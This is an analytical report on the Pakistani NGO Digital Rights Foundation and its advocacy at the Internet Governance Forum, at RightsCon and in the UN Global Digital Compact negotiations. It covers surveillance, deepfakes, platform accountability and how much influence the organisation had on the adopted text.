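# Digital Rights Foundation in global internet governance forums and the Global Digital Compact

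## Digital Rights Foundation and the forums where it works

Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) is a women-led Pakistani non-profit that works on online abuse, free expression, privacy and the accountability of technology companies. Nighat Dad, a lawyer, founded and directs it. In Pakistan, DRF runs a helpline for people who face harassment or blackmail online, takes on legal cases, trains journalists and students in digital safety, and publishes research on platforms and draft laws. It also speaks at conferences on internet policy abroad and takes part in United Nations processes. One of these processes led to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024.

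Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) has given two starting dates for its work. In a press release, it says it was founded in 2012. Mary Meisenzahl's *Toward a safe and open Internet in Pakistan* gives the same year, as does *Protecting digital rights in Pakistan*, a profile from IDRC, a Canadian research funder. But DRF's annual report for 2025, compiled by its communications lead, Vaneeza Jawad, says it has been "working since 2013". Both may be true if DRF was founded in 2012 and began regular work the next year.

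Meisenzahl writes that Dad became interested in internet governance and women's experience online while practising law between 2007 and 2009. When colleagues asked her for legal remedies against gendered abuse, she found no obvious ones, because Pakistan had no laws that dealt with it.

### Why a Pakistani NGO takes its case abroad

Pakistan has since passed a cybercrime law, the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA), which DRF relies on to help its clients while campaigning against the way the state applies it. Jawad writes that DRF's lawyers handled 68 legal complaints in 2025, mainly about harassment, blackmail and defamation, and mostly under three sections of PECA. According to DRF's research, the authorities have also used one of these, section 20 on online defamation, against journalists and critics of state institutions.

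In January 2025 parliament amended PECA. DRF objected to vague new offences such as spreading "fake news", to wide powers to block content, and to a new regulator, the Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority, and the tribunals set up alongside it. Three weeks before the amendments passed, the Global Network Initiative had already criticised the rushed procedure and the broad categories of unlawful content in the proposals (*GNI Statement on Ongoing Digital Repression in Pakistan*, 2025). The US-based monitor Freedom House later found the wording ambiguous enough to help officials remove content they dislike, according to Profit's *Pakistan ranked ‘Not Free’ in global internet freedom index*.

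The authorities held the journalist Sohrab Barkat for ten days under PECA over a YouTube video about Kashmir before he got bail, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Journalist Sohrab Barkat released on bail*. Journalism Pakistan's *Social media registration plan raises journalism concerns* describes a proposal to make large platforms, streaming services and digital creators register with a regulator.

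The authorities also suspended mobile internet across the province of Balochistan in August 2025 for "security reasons" and restored it after 15 days. Jawad cites an estimate by the website Top10VPN that internet shutdowns cost Pakistan $1.13 billion that year, the fourth-highest loss of any country. Freedom House gave Pakistan 27 points out of 100 for internet freedom in the year to May 2025 and rated it "Not Free". Other countries in the region scored much higher, with India at 51, Sri Lanka at 53 and Bangladesh at 45, according to Dawn's *Pakistan’s internet freedom sees sharp dip in past 15 years*.

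DRF works abroad partly because an NGO has limited means of influencing policy in Pakistan. Freedom House describes a military that has enormous influence over elections, government formation and policy, and that intimidates the media. An NGO can persuade a ministry there and still fail to change policy. DRF still tries to influence the government directly. In July 2026, it answered a government questionnaire on a draft data governance policy (Digital Rights Foundation, 2026). It welcomed the open consultation but pointed out that the draft relied throughout on a data protection law that Pakistan has never enacted, despite several drafts since 2018.

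The other part concerns the companies. In her foreword to the annual report, Dad writes that platforms repeatedly fail to moderate harmful content in languages other than English, or in a crisis, when speed matters most. A Pakistani regulator can block a platform, but a head office in another country sets the platform's moderation rules. Dad makes a similar argument about AI, calling rules made without diverse voices "a blueprint written by the few, for the few".

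A national NGO can also cite international commitments when it argues with its own government. The Global Network Initiative used this kind of argument when it reminded Pakistan of its duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty. Most of the texts that DRF has tried to influence have less legal force.

### What the forums can decide

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which governments held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, started a continuing UN process on digital development. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* covers the latest stage of that process, the General Assembly's twenty-year review in 2025 (WSIS+20). The summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual open meeting on internet policy. The IGF is "multistakeholder", which in UN usage means that companies, civil society and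 technical experts take part alongside governments.

The IGF is a forum for discussion and has no formal decision-making power, as Afnic, the body that manages France's .fr domain, points out. States gave it a time-limited mandate in 2005 and renewed it in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. On 17 December 2025, states made the IGF a permanent UN forum in the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which closed the WSIS+20 review. They gave it a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs but no new powers. They left funding for later and asked the Secretary-General for a proposal on how to sustain it.

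States argued over who should speak at the IGF. Global Partners Digital (2025), an NGO that followed the talks, reports that members of the G77, the main group of developing countries, believed that governments and industry in rich countries were making more and more of the decisions that affect them. Late in the negotiations, delegates discussed a separate segment of the IGF for governments, but settled on a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders participate. DRF's complaint that the Global South has too little say resembles the G77's, but a segment only for governments would have excluded DRF.

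The NGO Access Now organises RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. RightsCon has no official mandate and produces no text that any government has agreed to, but it is large. For the 2026 edition in Lusaka, Zambia, the organisers expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, from over 150 countries, with a programme of more than 500 sessions.

That edition never took place, and the reason shows how much even a private conference depends on a state. According to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), Zambian officials told the organisers on 27 April that Chinese diplomats were pressing the government over Taiwanese participants. The next evening, about a week before the opening, state media announced a postponement. Access Now says it then heard through informal channels that the conference could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded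 some communities, including the Taiwanese. It refused. The ministry's only formal letter cited "national values" and a need for fuller disclosure about the programme's themes.

In the UN General Assembly, only states negotiate and adopt texts, though NGOs can advise. For a large negotiation, the Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who hold consultations, write the drafts and look for wording that every government can accept. The WSIS+20 outcome and the Global Digital Compact are both General Assembly texts. One of the Compact's co-facilitators came from Zambia.

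### The Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. It binds no one legally. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, sums up its five objectives:

1. to close digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals;
2. to widen inclusion in the digital economy;
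3. to foster a safe and open digital space that respects human rights;
4. to advance responsible and equitable data governance;
5. to improve the international governance of AI.

The Compact's third objective is the closest to DRF's work. In it, states commit to refrain from internet shutdowns and call on technology companies to be more transparent and accountable. It was also among the most disputed parts of the Compact. Some states firmly opposed the term "technology-facilitated gender-based violence", arguing that governments had never agreed on it. The term covers the use of digital tools to abuse people because of their gender, which is the main concern of DRF's helpline. The WSIS+20 outcome of 2025 instead uses a longer phrase, gender-based violence that "occurs through or is amplified by the use of technology". An NGO that wants its own vocabulary in a UN text faces this kind of bargaining,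 and may lose the term even if the substance is kept.

The Global Digital Compact is non-binding, so its force depends on other texts repeating its language. The South Centre reports that within months of the Compact's adoption some governments were uneasy about doing this in other UN resolutions, which is a poor sign for its influence. However, 315 organisations from 93 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The General Assembly will review progress in 2027, and DRF and others can contribute to that review.

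Outsiders could influence the text in two main periods, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. In the first half of 2023, the co-facilitators, then Rwanda and Sweden, held general consultations and eight thematic sessions on subjects from data protection to AI, and stakeholders could join remotely. Zambia replaced Rwanda that October. Two more rounds of consultations followed in February and March 2024, and anyone could comment in writing on an outline of the Compact until 8 March.

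After that, the states took over. The co-facilitators sent out the first full draft on 1 April 2024 with a letter thanking those who had submitted written comments (United Nations, 2024). Their letter with the revised draft of 15 May said that it drew on inputs from "Member States and observers" (United Nations, 2024). Observers are bodies with formal standing at the UN, a category that excludes ordinary NGOs. Online meetings for stakeholders continued until August, so their arguments could still reach delegations, but by then they needed a delegation willing to put those arguments forward.

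### The ways in, and who decides afterwards

The easiest way to take part in a forum is to run or join a session. Access Now organises the programme at RightsCon, and any follow-up depends on the people who attend. The IGF has a further step, because the General Assembly has asked it to report its outcomes to UN bodies and has called on those bodies to take them into account. Speakers can put a problem on record at the IGF, but the procedure does not require UN bodies to consider it.

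A seat on an expert body offers a more direct way to influence the text. Nighat Dad served in her own right, not as DRF's representative, on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose members wrote joint recommendations while the Compact was under negotiation. States then decided what to do with them, and the South Centre records strong resistance from developed countries to new UN institutions, including some that the advisory body had proposed. An individual member's view therefore needed the support of fellow experts and then of governments.

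Organisations don't need an invitation to answer a UN call for input. The United Nations' *Contribute to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a guide to the first call, asked "anyone anywhere" to fill in a survey by 30 April 2023. Respondents chose among seven topics, including human rights online and the regulation of AI, and proposed core principles for each, along with commitments to achieve them. The form was available only in English because time and money were short. This language requirement is an obstacle for many groups in the Global South, though not for DRF. UN staff then compiled the responses and presented them to member states.

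Each submission to the open consultations on the Global Digital Compact competed with many others. By April 2024 the co-facilitators, Eneström and Milambo (2024), had counted more than 550 inputs on behalf of over 6,000 entities. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists papers from Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, from governments including China, Iran and the United States, and from many NGOs. It does not list DRF, but it stops at April 2023 and omits answers to the survey form, so DRF may still have contributed. Nobody had to reply to a submission or explain why its proposals were left out of the draft.

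Limited speaking time is one reason to sign a coalition text instead. In 2023, civil society organisations protested that the organisers had cut the thematic sessions from six hours to three, in a joint letter published by APC, a network of digital rights groups. The UN timeline confirms the three-hour length for the session on human rights, which ran from ten in the morning to one in the afternoon. For the meeting on the first draft in April 2024, Eneström and Milambo gave priority to speakers for groups and coalitions, with three minutes each. Single organisations came afterwards, "as time permits", with two minutes. A small NGO that joins a coalition can therefore be heard earlier, but it has less control over the statement because the members have to agree on the wording first.

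## What DRF argues at the Internet Governance Forum and RightsCon

DRF has made much the same argument at international forums since at least 2017. It says that surveillance and online abuse harm some people more than others, and that the people harmed most have the least say in how companies and governments respond.

DRF organised a panel called "Surveillance from the Margins" for the IGF in Geneva in December 2017. In its announcement, Digital Rights Foundation (2017) wrote that some surveillance targets people for their gender, race or class. But surveillance that formally treats everyone alike can also harm some people more than others, and DRF thought this got too little attention. For example, a leaked photo might embarrass a man but put a woman in danger from her relatives.

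The announcement also listed Dad as a speaker at a high-level session on digitisation and democracy and at a panel on online violence against women in politics, both scheduled for 19 December, the same day as DRF's own panel. The high-level session ran from ten to one and DRF's panel from eleven to noon, so she cannot have attended both in full.

Dad later spoke at an IGF session for parliamentarians, probably in 2024, representing the Oversight Board, not DRF. The Board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Digital Watch's *Collaborative approaches to address online harms* reports that she stressed the Board's independence and diverse membership.

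### The spyware roundtable

DRF returned to the subject of surveillance in June 2025, at the IGF in Lillestrøm, Norway. The session page (IGF, 2025) lists DRF as the organiser of an hour-long roundtable on spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone and copies its contents. Dad chaired it on 23 June, before the main programme began.

She opened with Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that governments have used against journalists, activists and politicians. She said that more than 500 companies now sell such tools to around 65 governments, but that the debate about regulating them still takes place mostly in the Global North. Her figures also appeared in heise online's *IGF25* (2025), a German news report on the forum.

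The transcript in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #254 Spyware Accountability in Global South* (2025) records what each panellist proposed:

| Panellist | Affiliation | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Apar Gupta | Internet Freedom Foundation, India | A possible moratorium on commercial spyware until states agree legal limits; aligned and transparent export controls; platforms to notify victims |
| David Kaye | University of California; former UN special rapporteur on free expression | As few permitted uses as possible; sanctions on abusive firms; lawsuits; the same human rights standards for exports as for use at home |
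| Elizabeth Davies | UK Foreign Office | A code of practice for states, then one for industry; better checks on exports |
| Rima Amin | Meta | Controls on both sellers and buyers; legal recourse for targets |
| Ana Gaitán | R3D, Mexico | Binding national laws that allow for corruption and impunity |
| Mohamad Najem | SMEX, Lebanon | Treating spyware as a business; closer cooperation among civil society groups |

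The transcript shows that the panel disagreed on the basic question of whether states should have these tools at all, though Digital Rights Foundation's *June 2025 Newsletter* (2025) makes it appear united behind transparency, stronger laws and judicial oversight. Davies said the UK government sees legitimate uses in national security and law enforcement, given proper safeguards. Kaye worried that states exploit any exception and wanted to leave them as little room as possible, though he thought an outright ban was not a realistic option for now. Dad, as moderator, did not take a side.

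Gupta used a case from India to show how little redress victims have. The Supreme Court set up an expert committee after the Pegasus revelations of 2021, and petitioners gave it their phones to examine. Four years later, its findings were still secret, even from the petitioners. Kaye pointed to a more hopeful case, in which a US court had awarded WhatsApp's owner Meta $168 million against NSO Group, though he warned that the award might not hold. Such a lawsuit is much easier for Meta than for a journalist in Lahore, and Amin said that targets need legal recourse they can actually use.

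Dad also previewed DRF's research on surveillance in four South Asian countries. She said telecom companies in Pakistan must make at least 2% of their customers, about 4 million people, available to a state interception system, "so 4 million people are under surveillance at any given time". That conclusion doesn't follow, because the requirement sets how many people the state must be able to monitor, and it may be monitoring far fewer. Even so, that capacity is a serious matter in a country where journalists face charges for what they publish.

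Davies explained the Pall Mall Process, a 2024 initiative by Britain and France to curb irresponsible trade in hacking tools. She conceded that it had not been inclusive enough. Twenty-four other states had backed its code of practice, and Ghana was the first from the Global South. She invited the panel to help shape the code for industry, which gave DRF a chance to influence it but did not yet change anyone's policy. DRF's own panel was not fully inclusive either, since Dad asked what surveillance looks like in Africa but none of her speakers came from there.

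### Deepfakes and the work of reporting them

The next day Dad joined a session for parliamentarians on protecting vulnerable groups online. According to the transcript in IGF's *Click with care* (2025), she said DRF's helpline had dealt with more than 20,000 complaints since 2016. In the previous year and a half, it had seen a rise in deepfakes, which are images or videos generated or altered with AI to show a real person doing something they never did. A sexual deepfake can destroy a woman's reputation even if no one believes it is real, and Dad said some victims had killed themselves.

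Her main complaint was that "survivors are forced to become investigators of their own harm." A victim has to find each copy of an image, report it, and report it again when someone reposts it. Many users in South Asia don't know how to do this, and those who know how have to use reporting systems in English. Some women who report an abuser then face more harassment.

Other speakers had similar problems, including some with far more power than an NGO (IGF, 2025). Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, said that Malaysia had required large platforms to hold a licence from January 2025, but Meta and Google still had not applied. She also complained that Meta verified the identity of advertisers targeting Singapore, where the government required it, but would not do the same for Malaysia. Raoul Manuel, a member of parliament from the Philippines, said that platforms skipped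 the first two hearings of a parliamentary inquiry because they had no office in the country, then came to the third after legislators threatened them with subpoenas and arrest.

### Dad's seat on the Oversight Board

In the same session, Dad cited two Oversight Board cases about deepfakes, one of an American celebrity and the other of a woman from India. Meta acted quickly on the American image, which the media had reported on. In the Indian case, she said, nobody at Meta escalated the image, and it was not added to the system that finds and removes matching copies until the Board raised the matter. The Board recommended that Meta treat AI-generated intimate images as non-consensual by default, so that victims would no longer depend on news coverage to prove harm.

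The Board, not DRF, made those recommendations to Meta. Dad helped make them as a Board member, and DRF's experience may well have informed her view. The moderator introduced her as a serving member in June 2025, and IGF's undated profile, *Nighat Dad*, also lists her seat.

Meta created the Oversight Board and funds it through a trust. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. One worry is that members will go easy on the company that pays for their work. Dad's remarks at the IGF give some evidence on both sides. She criticised Meta for scaling back its own searches for harmful content and leaving more of the work to users. But she also praised platforms that have "oversight mechanisms that are still working" and contrasted them with X, which she said had no accountability at all. That comparison favours Meta. Dad may be right about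 X, and she would be unlikely to sit on a body she thought useless, but listeners should know that she is a Board member when she compares the two companies.

### RightsCon in Taipei and Lusaka

DRF sent five people, including Dad, to RightsCon in Taipei in February 2025. According to Digital Rights Foundation's *February 2025 Newsletter* (2025), the programme included workshops on digital safety and panels on gendered disinformation. DRF also ran a booth about its helpline and helped launch the Digital Accountability Collective South Asia (DACSA), a regional coalition.

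DRF had planned discussions on technology-facilitated gender-based violence, running feminist helplines, and solidarity within the Global South for RightsCon in Lusaka in May 2026. The Zambian government's decision prevented them, and the reasons for that decision are still disputed.

Access Now blames Chinese pressure over the Taiwanese participants, and its account includes details that an ordinary administrative delay would not easily explain. A government press release endorsed the conference on 26 April. The next day, immigration officers began telling arriving participants that the event was off, before state media had announced anything. The informal conditions for going ahead would have excluded Taiwanese participants from the online sessions as well.

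Zambian officials gave other reasons, which changed over time. Before the ministry's letter about themes and values, the technology minister said some speakers still needed "administrative and security clearances", according to Human Rights Watch (2026). In late May, Thabo Kawana, a senior official at the information ministry, admitted to Daily Maverick (2026) that "diplomatic sensitivities" played a part, but denied that outside pressure drove the decision. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to a request for comment from Reuters (Satter, 2026).

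Some observers doubt Access Now's explanation. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, cites Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, who said human rights groups had blamed China without evidence. It also cites the Zambian scholar Sishuwa Sishuwa, who suggested that blaming Chinese pressure was a convenient cover for domestic motives. Zambia had a general election coming, and a conference of activists and journalists could have been unwelcome for that reason alone. *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (Li, 2026) treats the two explanations as compatible, with Chinese pressure, domestic politics and shrinking freedom online all contributing.

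This reading seems the most plausible. Olander has a point that the public evidence for Chinese pressure comes mainly from one side's account of private conversations. But Access Now was reporting what its own government partner had told it, and Kawana's admission fits that account better than it fits the earlier talk of clearances. It is harder to say how much the election mattered.

DRF published its response, *DRF Statement on the Cancellation of RightsCon* (2026), on 6 May. It held the Zambian government responsible and did not mention China or Taiwan. DRF wrote that "Global Majority countries must stop ceding the space" in which others shape technology and rights, and called on governments in the Global South to welcome such meetings. It also signed a joint statement with its DACSA partners.

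The statement does not quite fit the events. DRF complained that one part of the world has dominated these conversations for too long, but in this case a government in the Global South had shut the conversation down. If Access Now is right, that government acted under pressure from China, which is unlikely to be the part of the world DRF meant.

RightsCon (2026) announced a 24-hour online summit for 22 September, with a smaller programme that had no room for some of the original sessions. The next large forum in Africa is the IGF, which is due to meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. The schedule in IGF (2026) lists 359 sessions.

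### The Global South argument

DRF's speeches, statements and research add up to an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Platforms and AI tools often miss abuse in local languages, especially when the abuse is coded.
2. The victims have little redress. Reporting is slow and often in English, and their governments have little hold over the companies.
3. Victims, and the groups that help them, understand this abuse better than a distant head office does.
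4. So companies and governments should make rules and remedies together with the people affected.

DRF rarely spells out the third step, but the argument depends on it. Otherwise, Meta could answer the first two points by hiring more Urdu-speaking moderators and translating its forms, without having to share any decisions. At the Mozilla Festival in 2026, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *October 2026* (2026), Dad called for technology shaped by the communities it serves, which is a demand for influence as well as better service.

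DRF's largest body of evidence comes from its helpline, which handled 5,041 cases between May 2024 and December 2025, about 250 a month. Digital Rights Foundation's *May 2026* (2026) summarises a report that combines these case counts with feedback from survivors. The most common complaints were hacking, image-based abuse, blackmail, sextortion (threatening to release sexual images unless the victim pays or complies) and online threats.

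These cases show that many people in Pakistan need help and turn to an NGO for it. They don't show how common online abuse is, because they include only people who chose to come forward. Someone who has never heard of DRF, or who shares a phone with the relative she is afraid of, will not be in the data. The true number of victims is surely much higher, and the mix of complaints might be different if all of them came forward. In its newsletters, DRF reported 161 complaints for February 2025 and 200 for June 2025. Both are well below the average, so either other months were much busier or DRF counted cases differently in the report.

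The helpline data also fit the second premise better than the first. DRF says that abusers in Pakistan often use slang, code words and hints about a person's religion or politics, which a moderator or filter trained mainly on English could easily miss. But hacking a phone or posting a stolen nude photo requires no coded language, and a platform can match copies of an image without understanding Urdu. Local knowledge still matters in some of these cases, since a picture that looks innocent in California may be dangerous in rural Pakistan. Showing that moderation is worse in Urdu would require comparing how often platforms catch similar abuse in Urdu and in English, which a count of complaints doesn't measure.

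DRF's study of the killing of Sana Yousaf is more relevant to the language problem. After the 17-year-old TikTok creator was murdered in June 2025, DRF analysed over 180 videos, pictures and comments about her on five platforms. It found content that dehumanised women and incited harm against them, and also described posts celebrating her death. The study is good evidence of what such abuse looks like and that some of it got through moderation. It is weak evidence of how common the abuse is, because a notorious murder attracts unusual attention and 180 items are a tiny part of what people post. The study also doesn't compare the platforms' response with how they handled a similar killing in, say, France.

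DRF's more recent example involves AI tools. After the case of Muntaha Zahra, a seven-year-old from the Pakistani city of Sargodha, DRF found more than 20 TikTok accounts posting four to five fabricated videos a day, some of which recreated what had happened to her. DRF again chose an extreme case, but it shows that cheap AI tools let people produce this material faster than a family could report it.

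In Dad's speeches, the Oversight Board's two deepfake cases come closest to a comparison with richer countries. They are suggestive, but there are only two, and the American victim was a celebrity whose case had made the news. Dad herself said that platforms respond more slowly when the victim is not a public figure, so an unknown American woman might also wait a long time. Teo's example is a better comparison because it concerns the same company and service in neighbouring countries. It suggests that the difference lies partly in whether a government can make a company comply, which supports DRF's second premise.

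The third premise is plausible, and the helpline is DRF's best reason for believing it. People who answer calls from victims every day learn things that a policy team abroad will not. It is also unclear who counts as "the people affected". At the IGF, Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan feminist organisation Pollicy, pointed out that many marginalised women were not in the room to describe their own experience. DRF can pass on what its callers say, but the callers did not elect it, and a government can also claim to speak for them.

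### What Pakistan's government means by it

Pakistan's government also says that the Global South has too little say over technology. In September 2026 the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that decisions about the risks of AI could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". He warned that if a few countries set the pace of AI development and held others back, safety could become a pretext for exclusion, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Two months later in Islamabad, the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, made a similar complaint and asked for open-source models and fair access to AI infrastructure, as The Express Tribune's *AI must not deepen inequality* (2026) reports.

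DRF would agree with much of this. Dad has joined discussions about building local AI infrastructure to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. But Dar and Khawaja are mainly concerned about countries being left out, and their remedy is access to the technology and a seat for Pakistan where others write the rules. DRF is also concerned about people inside those countries, who need protection from their own governments as well as from companies. Local data centres could free Pakistan from foreign control but also put more data within reach of the interception system that Dad described at the IGF.

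Dad and a former IT minister in the audience debated these two views at the "Click with Care" session. The former minister described enacting a cybercrime law in 2016, with 28 new penalties, against resistance from "interest groups" that the speaker linked to commercial funding. The transcript doesn't identify the speaker or the country, but the description fits Pakistan and PECA. The former minister wanted countries to stop "begging" the platforms and argued that East and West have different values. Dad replied that civil society's job is to look critically at laws and hold both governments and platforms to account.

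## How DRF's views reached the Global Digital Compact

DRF tried to influence the Global Digital Compact mainly through a coalition that wanted the text to address gender. Nighat Dad also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI while states were negotiating the compact. No submission by DRF alone has been found. DRF is not on the United Nations list of written contributions or among the 35 signatories of APC's *Civil Society Participation in the United Nations Global Digital Compact Process* (2023), the joint letter about shortened sessions. It may still have commented on the drafts in 2024.

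### The feminist principles

On 14 March 2023, APC and the UN's population agency, UNFPA, held a consultation on the Compact in New York, during the annual session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women. DRF and at least 17 other organisations took part. One outcome of the consultation was APC's *Joint Submission to the Global Digital Compact on Gender* (2023), which called for a binding human rights framework and for action against the "unbridled power and market excesses" of global platforms. DRF's participation in the consultation does not mean that it helped write the submission.

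DRF had a larger part in developing a set of feminist principles. In 2023, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi) set up a coalition with DRF, APC, UNFPA, UN Women and others. The members wrote the principles together and presented them to governments, according to AUDRi's *Negotiations on the Global Digital Compact are underway!* (2024). APC reports that DRF also helped convene an event before the 2023 IGF at which participants discussed and refined the principles.

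AUDRi's *The Feminist Principles for Including Gender in the GDC* (2023) sets out ten principles. The coalition wanted states to pass laws against technology-facilitated gender-based violence, with quick redress for survivors, and to make technology companies disclose what they do and why. It also wanted a ban on surveillance tools that cannot be used in line with human rights law, and a moratorium on high-risk AI systems until there are adequate safeguards. But it no longer asked for binding standards, and it left out the market power of the platforms, a problem that other critics considered central. Governments would find the shorter list easier to accept.

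AUDRi also submitted the ten principles to the UN as comments on the Pact for the Future, on behalf of nine organisations, including DRF. This is the clearest case of written input to the negotiations in DRF's name.

The coalition's main request was a separate principle on gender equality, and the co-facilitators put one in their first draft. In its description of the Internet Governance Forum session *Beyond the GDC* (2025), AUDRi attributes the principle in the final text to its own advocacy and that of its members and partners.

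That is plausible, because the coalition's ideas reached people close to the drafting. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, spoke at the event before the IGF, and Australia's online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she had talked to him about the principles. However, the co-facilitators might well have written a gender equality principle anyway, since gender equality was already one of the UN's development goals and two of the coalition's members were UN agencies that could argue for it from the inside. If the coalition was the reason for it, DRF deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much.

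### Dad's seat on the advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 39-member advisory body on 26 October 2023 (Dawn, 2023). Dad said she would serve as a global expert and bring a human rights perspective. She was glad that the conversation "won't be dominated by only the Global North" (Pakistan Press Foundation, *Pakistan's Nighat Dad joins UN chief Antonio Guterres' high-level AI advisory board*). She also wanted to draw attention to the "real-time threats and vulnerabilities" that marginalised communities face (Shehzad, 2023, *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's advisory board on AI*).

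DRF nevertheless treated the appointment as its own milestone. In DRF's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), Dad mentions it in the same paragraph as DRF's admission to the Global Network Initiative. DRF's work was surely one reason the UN chose her, and it shaped what she knew. But DRF itself had no seat on the body, and her colleagues there did not answer to it.

The body's work overlapped with the negotiations on the Compact:

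- **December 2023:** The advisory body published its interim report, which set out the functions that international AI governance should perform, beginning with regular assessments of where AI is heading.
- **1 April 2024:** The co-facilitators issued the first draft of the Compact. It already included a scientific panel on AI, a yearly dialogue, a fund and a UN digital office.
- **15 May 2024:** In the first revision, they turned the dialogue into an "International Contact Group on AI Governance" and added an intergovernmental process on data, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*.
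- **26 June 2024:** In the second revision, they brought back the dialogue and kept the fund, but without a target sum.
- **16 July 2024:** This was the deadline for objections to the third revision. Under the UN's "silence procedure", a text counts as agreed if no state objects in time. States did object, according to Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact*, which also complained that the revision was not public.
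- **19 September 2024:** The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- **22 September 2024:** The General Assembly adopted the Compact.

The final report made seven recommendations. Most of them had a counterpart in the first draft of the Compact, and states then adopted some and weakened others:

| Advisory body's final recommendation | First draft, April 2024 | Adopted Compact |
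|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Panel reporting every six months | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Yearly dialogue including civil society and companies | Adopted, without the twice-yearly schedule |
| Exchange for AI standards | Call on standards bodies to work together | Exchange absent; a similar call kept |
| Network of centres for building AI capacity | Partnerships on training, data and computing power | Network absent; partnerships kept |
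| Global fund for AI | Fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | Weakened to a request for voluntary financing options |
| Global framework for AI data | Common definitions and standards for data in general | Weakened to a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Office for digital and emerging technology | Weakened to a request for a proposal for a general digital office |

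### Were the recommendations "integrated"?

DRF announced in its *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the advisory body's recommendations "are now integrated" in the Compact. This is a fair description for the panel and the dialogue. States followed through on both in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. "Integrated" is too strong for the other five recommendations. For example, the advisory body recommended a fund, but the Compact only requests financing options.

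The bigger difficulty is that the final report came out three days before the Compact's adoption, when the panel, the dialogue, the fund and the office had been in the United Nations drafts for more than five months. The co-facilitators therefore cannot have taken them from the final report. In April, Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) warned the co-facilitators not to pre-empt the advisory body, which was still consulting.

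There are signs that the advisory body still influenced the drafts through its interim report. The co-facilitators' second revision included a commitment to "assess the future directions and implications of AI systems", which closely follows the first function in the interim report. The technology envoy's office both supported the advisory body and collected contributions to the Compact, so ideas could easily pass from one to the other. In the adopted Compact, states declined to do what the body had proposed on a global fund, but they credited it by name and told the Secretary-General to take its recommendations on the fund into account when he drew up the financing options.

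The advisory body probably did influence the Compact, but less than DRF's newsletter suggests, and mostly before the body's final report. In the newsletter, DRF credits the advisory body rather than itself, as Dad did when she discussed the Compact on Pakistani television. But the newsletter introduces the news with "DRF is proud to announce", so a reader could easily miss the distinction.

Dad's own contribution is even harder to identify. The 39 members made their recommendations jointly, and there is no way to tell from the text who argued for what. Even a change that matches her stated aims may have had other causes. For example, the first draft didn't specify where the scientific panel's members should come from, while the United Nations' June revision required "balanced geographic representation". Dad wanted this, but it is also a common rule for UN bodies, and developing countries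 had strong reasons of their own to demand it.

Global Partners Digital could make a similar case for its own influence. In April it asked for the panel to report yearly instead of every six months, and in June the co-facilitators made that change. Its submission may have persuaded them, but a delegation may have worried about the cost, or the scientists the co-facilitators consulted may have said that six months was too short.

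Better evidence of Dad's influence would be a proposal in which she used distinctive wording before it appeared in a draft, or a public statement by a co-facilitator or fellow member that she had changed their mind. DRF's newsletter contains neither. She may have had a lot of influence in private meetings, as members of such bodies often do, but the published texts can't confirm it.

### Violence, platforms and surveillance in the adopted text

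Whoever deserves the credit, the Compact includes some of what DRF wanted, especially on gender-based violence. States make gender equality a guiding principle and promise to "counter and eliminate" violence that happens through technology or that technology makes worse. They also promise measures for redress that protect privacy and free expression. They do not promise the specific laws that the coalition had asked for, and in one passage they weakened the first draft's commitment to "eliminate and prevent" such violence to "counter and address" it.

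On platform accountability, states "call on" companies to respect human rights, prevent abuses and give victims access to a remedy, but companies are not obliged to comply. Two of the requests fit DRF's work well. One is for platforms to be more open about content moderation in local languages, and the other is for reporting channels that advocates could use on users' behalf. The co-facilitators included both from the first draft on, and both remained in the adopted Compact. If platforms act on the second, it could help an organisation like DRF report abuse for a caller who cannot manage an English form.

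The text on surveillance is the weakest. The first draft would have required states to bring their surveillance and encryption laws into line with international standards on privacy, free expression, due process and effective recourse. By June the co-facilitators had cut this to compliance "with international law", and states adopted that version. Privacy is part of international law, so the legal substance may be much the same, but an NGO now has to argue that the commitment covers privacy, when it could have cited the first draft's wording. The adopted commitment also contains no ban or moratorium of the kind the feminist principles demanded.

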